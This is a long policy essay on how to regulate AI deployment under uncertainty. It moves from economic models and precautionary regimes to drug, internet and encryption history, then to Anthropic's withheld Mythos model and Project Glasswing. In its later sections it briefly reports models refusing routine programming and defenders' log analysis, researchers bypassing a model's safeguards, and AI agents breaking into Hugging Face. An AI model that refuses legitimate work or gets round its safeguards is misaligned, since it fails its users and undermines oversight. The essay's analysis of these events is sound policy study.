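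The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then caps the firm's use at that path and updates the cap as news arrives. The firm can go more slowly without penalty. In the two-period example, if only use can reveal whether the technology is good and a small trial is enough to do so, the cap would allow a trial in the first period and, if the technology proved good, full use in the second.

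The speed limit works because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit allows, it probably knows something worrying, and society gains from its caution too. If it goes as fast as the limit allows, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. This guarantee holds however the firm learns, although a regulator who knew how it learned might do better. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, a speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. The regulator could therefore keep to it without binding itself in advance.

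A slower pace can also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same kind of limit is still best if a bad technology may become a good one as safeguards improve, as long as harm is no easier to fix at larger scales.

They leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They also think, with hindsight, that the six-month training pause that prominent figures called for in 2023 would have been premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. They wrote this in June 2026, before that autumn's rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

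| Model | How people learn | Can they undo use? | Best policy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes | In some sectors | Spread gradually, and more slowly if damage grows with productivity | Use teaches nothing |
| Gans | Through use or in the laboratory | Both cases | Use sooner if use teaches and people can go back | Harm is gradual and soon visible |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through a limited trial | Yes | Release or trial, then approval or withdrawal | Assumes that withdrawal works |
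| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways, unknown to the regulator | No | A speed limit that changes with new information | Leaves enforcement open |

### Which harms can people afford to learn from?

Learning from use makes sense when a harm is frequent, easy to see and possible to undo. If an AI assistant gives customers wrong answers about refunds, the company will hear about it within days and can correct the answers. A long testing period would delay the benefit and probably reveal less than a week of real complaints would.

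Some harms are frequent and visible but hard to undo, such as the sexualised pictures that people made with Grok. Regulators had little to learn from that episode, since sexual deepfakes already existed. When regulators already know how a harm comes about, they can require safeguards before release without first waiting to learn more or learning from use.

Use is a poor way to learn about rare harms. Suppose an AI product seriously injures one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 people would have less than a 10 percent chance of showing even one injury, so seeing none would be weak evidence of safety. If the harm is also sudden and irreversible, as an engineered pandemic would be, wider use would increase the danger long before it provided useful evidence. Limits on scale, tests in closed settings and small trials whose damage can't spread are better suited to such harms.

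Latent harms need a different approach, because neither waiting nor wider use reveals them unless someone is measuring. Researchers found the Polish doctors' apparent loss of skill only by comparing records. Releasing a tool to some people first helps, because the others provide a comparison. Researchers measured the effects of AI in Swedish breast screening and among customer support agents this way. If everyone had received these tools on the same day, the effects would have been much harder to separate from other changes.

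A single AI model can raise all of these problems. A company could release it widely for writing and customer service, where mistakes are easy to find and correct, while limiting its help with hacking or virology to a few vetted users. Regulators would then choose how to learn about each use, but this works only while the company controls access to the model.

### What the models leave out

All four models assume that a regulator can act as soon as it learns something. In practice, acting may take decades, as it did with steamboat boilers. In the two-period example, a bad technology that users could abandon causes an average loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 for each extra period it stays in use. If the regulator takes a whole period to withdraw it, adopting now is worth 4 instead of 10, the same as if adoption were irreversible. A slow government should therefore treat many reversible technologies as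 irreversible and rely more on trials before release.

Rules that adapt to new information could reduce this delay, but someone has to decide in advance which information should change them. Kolt and colleagues find that major AI rules include ways to revise them but don't specify what would trigger a revision. They partly defend this because nobody can list every contingency. But without agreed triggers, debate over the evidence starts only after the harm has begun.

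In the models, users also benefit as soon as they adopt a technology, without first spending years reorganising. The models therefore can't show whether firms use a delay to prepare, which largely determines how much is lost by delaying.

The most serious omission is rivalry between countries. Guerreiro and colleagues say that their analysis covers one country and that cooperation is essential when harm crosses borders. Two countries might each prefer that the other adopt AI first. For example, suppose adoption is irreversible and both countries learn the truth after one period. A country that waits gets 8 and one that adopts now gets 4, so neither races to adopt.

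The calculation changes if the harm crosses borders. Suppose a bad technology does 30 of harm to each country every period once either uses it, and no more if both do. If one country adopts now, the other gets −4 by waiting and 4 by adopting too, since waiting gives up the benefits without avoiding the harm. Both countries would then adopt, although each would get 8 if both waited. In this example, neither gains by breaking an agreement to wait, as long as it trusts the other to keep it. If going first also brought a lasting military or commercial advantage worth more than 4, trust would not be enough, and each country would need a way to check whether the other was complying and to penalize cheating.

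## How do precautionary and permissive regimes compare?

Economists' models of learning assume a regulator who can put a probability on the danger. Governments often can't, so they fall back on a default. A precautionary regime restricts an activity until someone shows it is safe, and a permissive regime allows it until someone shows it does harm. Most countries have both. For example, a company needs permission to sell a new heart drug but not a new spreadsheet.

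### Weak precaution, strong precaution and permission

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and its supporters disagree about what it means. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) finds weak versions like this one unobjectionable, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version, which covers any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

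Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from the lawyer Richard Stewart. The AI examples in the table are illustrations, not Stewart's.

| Version | What regulators do when the danger is uncertain | A possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | They may act without proof of harm | Congress regulates AI agents before any disaster |
| Margin of safety | They keep activity below the level where harm has appeared | Companies run fewer agents at once than the number that caused trouble in tests |
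| Best available technology | They require the best safeguards unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | Developers must use the strongest known filters against misuse |
| Prohibition | They ban the activity unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | No release until the developer shows that the model is safe |

The permissive alternative is often called permissionless innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that if inventors must first seek officials' approval, people will get fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. He says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer through trial and error. The history of American steamboats supports this argument only in part. Steamboats were becoming safer before any effective law, but their safety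 probably improved faster after the 1852 law.

### Two errors, and who notices them

A regulator can err by allowing a harmful product or by blocking a good one. Suppose 10 of 100 new products are harmful. A strict test blocks 9 of them but also 18 of the 90 good ones. A lenient test blocks 6 harmful products and 5 good ones. The strict test therefore blocks 3 more harmful products and 13 more good ones, so it is better only if the harm from a harmful product is more than about four times the benefit from a good one. Only a more accurate test could reduce both errors.

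People harmed by a product often know it and can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but people who would have gained from a blocked product rarely find out. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI than without it. If a regulator had forbidden the AI system, screening would have missed cancer in about 76 more women in a group that size, and none of them could have known that the rule was the reason.

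Sunstein attributes part of the appeal of precaution to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. People also worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. In most of the European Environment Agency's cases, by contrast, governments acted too slowly. Both can be right, since regulators may overreact to a sudden, visible harm while neglecting a latent one like asbestos. But a sudden harm that hasn't happened yet is as easy to neglect as a latent one.

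### Can precaution go too far to be useful?

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that if any possible risk is enough to forbid a choice, every choice is forbidden, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A hospital that refuses an AI system may miss cancers, and one that buys it may come to rely on a tool that fails. In practice, regulators avoid paralysis by considering only some of the risks. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

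Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle because it forces firms to research the dangers of their own products. Strong precaution need not lead to paralysis, as drug regulation shows. Regulators apply it to one class of products, and a company can get the ban on a drug lifted by passing an agreed test, the clinical trial. AI developers have no comparable agreed test of whether a model is safe, so they might never be able to meet a strict burden of proof.

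In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts a narrower kind of precaution, against catastrophe. He argues that people sometimes underrate very large losses, and that politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. When nobody knows the probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, regulators may be drawn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

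Following maximin can lead to silly choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the 5 is very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where probabilities are unknown, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are credible. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls it a terrible general rule but an attractive one under similar conditions.

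An engineered pandemic may meet Gardiner's conditions, but a decision to stop AI altogether may not. People care a great deal about the medicines AI might bring, and the worst outcome without AI could also be a pandemic. If both options could end in the same catastrophe, maximin gives no reason to prefer either one.

Another rule, minimax regret, also counts forgone benefits. Regret is the gap between what happened and the best that could have happened, and the rule selects the option whose worst regret is smallest. In the earlier illustration, a 90-day delay lost at most 0.23 years of full benefit and might prevent a harm worth ten years. If delay were certain to prevent the harm, the rule would favour any delay that lost less than five years of benefit. It would reject a permanent ban, because all the benefits together were worth almost 12 years, which is more than the harm. But the rule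 ignores probability, so it would recommend the 90-day delay even if the chance of harm were one in a million.

### Weitzman's fat tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail when losses have a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. He was writing about climate change, where scientists have too little experience of extreme warming to rule out the worst cases.

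An invented example shows the mechanism. Income has a 1 percent chance of falling. The chance that it falls by more than a factor of x is either

thin tail: 0.01 × e^(−(x − 1))

fat tail: 0.01 × x^(−a)

where a smaller a means a fatter tail. With risk aversion of 2, a fall by a factor of x reduces wellbeing by x − 1, counted in units of one halving of income. The table gives the expected loss in those units. It depends on the cap, which is the largest fall in income that the calculation allows.

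| Cap on the fall in income | Thin tail | Fat tail, a = 1 | Fatter tail, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.01 | 0.14 | 20 |

The cap on losses makes no difference when the tail is thin, but when the tail is fat, the expected loss keeps growing as the cap rises, so society should apparently give up almost anything to avoid the risk. Gains do not offset this, because even infinite income would add only as much wellbeing as halving income would take away.

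William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this conclusion needs special assumptions about how bad and how likely extreme poverty is. People do not spend everything they have to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck added that if the loss from a catastrophe is capped, a thin tail can justify as much spending as a fat one, and that the same money has to cover many possible catastrophes. Weitzman acknowledged that the answer depends on the cap and did not recommend unlimited spending.

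For AI, extinction is the natural upper limit on losses, and Jones's model treats it as a finite loss. Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to trust an average that leaves out the worst cases, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on preventing them. It also gives no reason for precaution against an AI system that could do no worse than write bad advertisements.

### Drug approval

Drug approval is the best-studied precautionary regime. A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time companies withdrew it in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug. The manufacturer had already given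 trial tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, and 17 American children are known to have been born with defects as a result.

Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide under a 1938 law that required companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, after the scandal, Congress passed a stricter law that also required them to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide is therefore evidence for the 1938 law, and the 1962 law has to be judged by what it added.

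In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before it and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost as much as they would from a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs, even after counting what they saved by no longer buying useless ones.

Later work attributed less of the decline to the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that the productivity of drug research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. That leaves a roughly twofold fall that American regulation could explain. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved before 1962 and found more than 1,000 ineffective, so some of the missing drugs probably would not have worked.

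Faster review may benefit patients without removing the protection that review provides. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while dangerous drugs approved in the period caused the loss of at most 56,000. The right standard for approval also varies with the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept about a 25 percent chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5 percent.

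These losses do not apply directly to AI. Doctors can prescribe a new pill the day it is approved, so a month's delay loses almost a month of its full benefit. A firm that needs years to reorganise around AI loses much less from a month's delay, as long as it can keep preparing.

### The internet after 1997

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published a policy for online commerce that called for the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions. Congress had already protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. The share of American households with internet access rose from 18 percent in 1997 to 50 percent in 2001. Online sales grew from about 1 percent of retail sales in 2000 to about 15 percent in 2023.

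The Manhattan Institute credits deliberate policy choices for this growth. Those choices probably helped, but the internet also spread quickly in European countries with stricter privacy laws. The EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives better evidence. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that afterward about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The loss of apps that were never written is as hard to see as the losses of patients waiting for a drug.

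Some harms took much longer to recognise. Americans reported $17.8 million of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2001 and $16.6 billion in 2024, though part of the rise reflects better reporting. Facebook opened to one college after another from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the staggered dates to estimate that Facebook's arrival increased severe depression among students by about 7 percent, but they did not publish the estimate until 2022.

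A permissive regime is supposed to address harm after it occurs, usually through the courts. Congress weakened that remedy by limiting lawsuits against websites before anyone knew what the harms would be. The internet's record is therefore a poor guide to what a permissive regime with strong liability would have done.

### Encryption controls

For much of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only a weak version with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computer time. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had already spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters exported PGP's code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

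After court challenges and pressure from industry, the US government lifted most of its controls on encryption exports in 2000. But software makers had left support for the weak keys required by the controls in their products. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force many connections to use these keys, and about a third of secure websites were vulnerable. The controls did little to keep encryption from foreigners, and they weakened the security of ordinary users for 15 years after most of them were lifted.

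Encryption rules failed partly because anyone could copy the software. Drugs are easier to control because they have to be made in a factory. Controlling an AI model is more like controlling a drug as long as a company keeps the model on its own computers, but once someone publishes or steals its parameters, it can be copied like encryption software.

### Extraordinary measures, or resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan cite the encryption controls in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. Their test distinguishes between policies that people often group together as precautionary.

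| Policy | Restricts before harm is shown | Burdens people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes | No | No |
| 1990s encryption controls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A law requiring safety tests before a model's release | Yes | For misuse, but not for accidents | No |
| An emergency order blocking a model | Yes | For misuse, but not for accidents | Yes |
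| A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders | Yes | Yes | No |

Drug approval, one of the strictest regimes in the world, has only one of these features. Compulsory DNA screening has two, although Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening as part of resilience. Screening's low cost probably matters more than how many of the features it has.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some limited controls. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time, and they call limits on chip exports modest. But they expect withholding models to gain a few months at most, because rivals catch up and capable models soon become widely available. Nuclear non-proliferation has needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to make. To keep AI capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight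 ones. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would then gain more powers of this kind with every new technology, and they ask supporters of such measures to specify where they would stop.

Supporters of permissive regimes prefer to spend on resilience. After worms spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and tested software automatically, without restricting access to computers. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older argument for "dual purpose" precautions, which bring some benefit even if the feared danger never appears. Spending on resilience fits that description, so governments would rarely regret it.

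Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected it. Many agencies have to cooperate, Congress has to find the money, and officials can block action at many points. Restricting a few companies is easier, and it is more satisfying because those companies create the risk.

### What does "emergent" justify?

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson notes that earlier technologies also caused bubbles, lost jobs and a period of "safety chaos" before regulation. But he argues that AI, unlike cars, may learn to build better AI. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe the argument, AI's risks are emergent, so even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do, and this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market.

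Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, also observes that people at AI companies continue work that they warn could destroy the world. If they can't restrain themselves, only an outside rule will restrain them. That is a good argument for some outside rule, but it doesn't establish which rule to adopt.

Before Thompson's essay, Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always had unpredictable effects on society. They cited the popularity of AI companions, which surprised most observers. But Thompson's "emergent" refers mainly to what a model can do, and theirs to what happens when people use it. Testers can often find an unexpected hacking skill before release, as they did with several models in 2026, but they can't learn in a laboratory how millions of teenagers will treat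 a companion. Thompson's argument therefore supports compulsory testing, with the power to hold back a model that fails, better than it supports a fixed list of banned capabilities, which would miss the unexpected ones.

Lifland takes a stronger precautionary position. He wants an early pause and then an international slowdown, but if the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China. Sunstein's objection is weaker against this plan because Lifland weighs the danger of stopping against the danger of continuing.

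In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and colleagues look for a position between these camps. They sort views by two questions, whether AI could transform society and whether human and organisational bottlenecks will slow its effects. Many AI executives answer yes to the first question and ignore the second, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Others take the bottlenecks seriously but want to preserve existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and want to reform the institutions. In medicine, they would ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing instead of simply accepting that clinical trials are slow.

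The essay announces a research organisation, STABL, rather than setting out a detailed plan. It accepts that slowing change can provide useful time but does not specify when governments should do so. Its position suits slow benefits well, because those benefits arrive through institutional reform. It gives less guidance on what to do in the week after a sudden attack.

### Resilience can be slow too

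Resilience also takes time to build, because much of it is complementary investment. Hospitals have to hire security staff, replace old systems, train people and rehearse for failures, and attackers can strike before this work is done.

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 support both sides. According to the NCSC, good security practice could have prevented nearly all the British incidents, so resilience works. But many organisations had not adopted well-known defences.

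Suppose defences spread as slowly as the benefits in the 90-day illustration, reaching half of organisations after ten years. About 3 percent of organisations would have them six months after they became available. If defences instead reached half of organisations in one year, about 30 percent would have them after six months. Few hospitals can become secure in a few months, so the claim that withholding a model gains only that much time is an argument against relying on resilience alone as well as against restriction.

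Some forms of resilience spread much faster. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of computers in days. A few companies make most synthetic DNA, and having few producers also helped governments act quickly on CFCs. Governments should expect quick results where a few organisations can protect everyone else, and plan for years of work where each school or hospital has to protect itself.

### Which conditions favour which regime?

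The historical cases suggest five conditions to check before choosing a default.

| | Favours precaution | Favours permission |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Severe and hard to undo | Limited and repairable |
| Evidence | A test before release can find the danger | Only wide use can reveal it |
| Control | Few suppliers, hard to copy | Anyone can copy it |
| Delay | People can prepare meanwhile | Benefits start at once and stop with the ban |
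| Remedy afterwards | Victims are dead, unknown or impossible to compensate | Courts can make the firm pay |

Thalidomide met four of the five conditions for precaution. The exception was the one about delay, since a useful drug would have helped people at once. Encryption met almost none of the conditions for precaution. Online shopping met most of the conditions for permission, while Facebook's effect on students was too hard to see for the courts to remedy.

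An AI model's ability to help design a virus meets most of the conditions for precaution. Testers can look for it before release, the worst damage is irreversible, and almost nobody needs it for ordinary work. It can't be controlled once the model's parameters are public, so any restriction has to come before that. A writing assistant meets the conditions for permission because its mistakes are small and people benefit immediately.

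AI help with finding software flaws is harder to classify. Tests can detect whether a model has this skill, but defenders need it as much as attackers do, and an attacker who loses access to one tool may find another. A short restriction makes sense if defenders use the time to fix flaws. A long one would repeat the mistake of the encryption controls, which left ordinary users with weaker protection.

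AI's benefits arrive slowly, which strengthens the case for short, targeted precaution. Some of its harms arrive suddenly, so relying on courts afterwards is harder to justify. Neither approach helps much with loneliness or lost skills, which victims may never trace to AI. For those harms, a permissive regime can work only if someone measures the effects from the start, and firms that profit from the product have little reason to pay for the measurement.

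## Does holding back a model slow attackers or defenders more?

Holding back a model that is good at hacking gives attackers time as well as defenders. It helps only if defenders can use early access to put working protections in place before attackers get the same capability elsewhere. The best evidence so far is how Anthropic handled its Claude Mythos models in 2026.

### How a new capability spreads

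At first only a few companies can afford to train a model with a new capability. Better chips and training methods then bring the cost down. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

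Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that falling costs let more developers reach any given level of performance and let the biggest spenders go further than before. So the biggest spenders tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else has some time before it spreads. Helen Toner calls that time an adaptation buffer. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, she doubts that governments can keep a capability scarce for long, and would use the buffer to prepare.

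Much of that preparation doesn't require the new model. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that a thief gains less. Any organisation can do these things during the buffer if somebody warns it in time. But it may need a model as good as the attackers' to find flaws in its own software before they do.

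The buffer seems to be getting shorter. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests the gap was six to ten months. Commey (2026) reports these figures in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and cautions that the evidence on long attacks comes from only a handful of exercises. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

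A particular attacker's wait may differ from the gap between release dates. A government agency might steal a model or buy access through an intermediary much sooner. But some models are easy to download and hard to run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. It recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small hospitals or petty criminals have.

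### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a defender-first window, which is a period when selected defenders can use a new model before the public can. Anthropic gave the model to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix their software before similar models spread.

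A head start is worth more if the model is far ahead of what attackers have. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

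Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models. According to Epoch AI, some of them had looked at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests had become too easy to separate the best models.

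The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, published serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Glasswing also paid for far more searching than before. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview mainly raises fewer false alarms. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the belief that it finds flaws better than other models "just not true". Neither objection applies to exploits, where the tests show a clear jump.

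That jump may have lengthened the buffer. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to catch up with a model seven months ahead of it. They would match Mythos Preview's exploit skills between about March and June 2027, although one unusually strong release could end the buffer sooner.

Anthropic held back the whole model from the public for only nine weeks after the first announcement. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company was adding partners by early June. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 passes riskier requests, such as some about hacking or biology, to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted defenders.

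The public waited nine weeks for help with writing, programming and research from a model of this class, while its most dangerous hacking skills stayed restricted. Restricting those skills delays far fewer benefits than withholding the model altogether. But Anthropic set the safeguards to also block many requests that are probably harmless, including some routine programming.

### What the defenders fixed

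Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, issued more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, but the browser fixes protect everyone who installs the update.

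Open-source software got far fewer fixes. Anyone can use and modify such software, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count of reports and patches. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself.

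| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The speed at which people can work limits how quickly flaws are fixed. Security firms check many of the findings by hand, and then maintainers have to write, test and release a fix. By May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They judged 91 percent to be real and 62 percent to be serious. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down its reports.

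In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, which may explain part of the difference. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor, and had nine still to assess. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent as serious.

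VulnCheck could trace 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had used only two of them. The flaws may not have been worth attacking, or defenders may have fixed them in time, but we can't tell which from the count.

Companies repaired their own software much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was because the firms were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. How quickly a flaw gets fixed may depend more on who is responsible for the code than on which model found it.

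### Who does a restriction delay?

A restriction delays only people who can't get a comparable model some other way. In Commey's economic model, a sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, finds a substitute at a random time, and so does a defender whom the developer has not given access. If λ is the rate per year at which someone finds one, the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years and

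chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates of getting a substitute are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of nearly 13 months and about 17 months. After a year of restriction, attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50 percent chance. Whenever attackers have the higher rate, a restriction leaves them with the capability for longer than defenders, on average. Publishing the model would then do more for defenders. In this example, it would raise their chance of having the capability after a year by 50 percentage points and attackers' chance by 39.

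Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was in this position in July 2026, after the break-in by AI agents that worries Amodei. Its staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on their own computers. OpenAI linked the break-in to its internal tests, in which its agents ran with reduced safeguards. Safeguards therefore hindered the defenders and did not stop the attack, though Commey notes that nobody has shown that publishing more models would have prevented it.

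Defenders also lost access in June, when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the suspension did little to keep that skill from attackers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned first to some American organisations while other Glasswing partners waited.

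Even if attackers find substitutes for a withheld model faster than defenders do, that alone does not justify publishing it. Petty criminals have neither the money nor the contacts to find a substitute, so publication could raise their chance of having the capability from almost zero to 100 percent. Attackers may also gain more from the model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication still helps them slightly more than it helps defenders. Nobody can recall a published model if the decision turns out to be wrong.

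Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and publication with almost no safeguards. With the illustrative values, the best policy is a defender-first window of about 1.7 years, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards is best in 44 percent, the window in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and publication with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Widening that range raised the share for controlled access from 8 to 32 percent. Publication does best when many outside defenders would put the model to good use, and controlled access does best when casual misuse would be severe.

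### The odds of a head start

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Commey's formula is

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate per year at which defenders finish, λ is the rate per year at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

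The table uses Commey's attackers, with λ at 0.95.

| Defenders' average time to finish | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 89% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 1 year (μ = 1) | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
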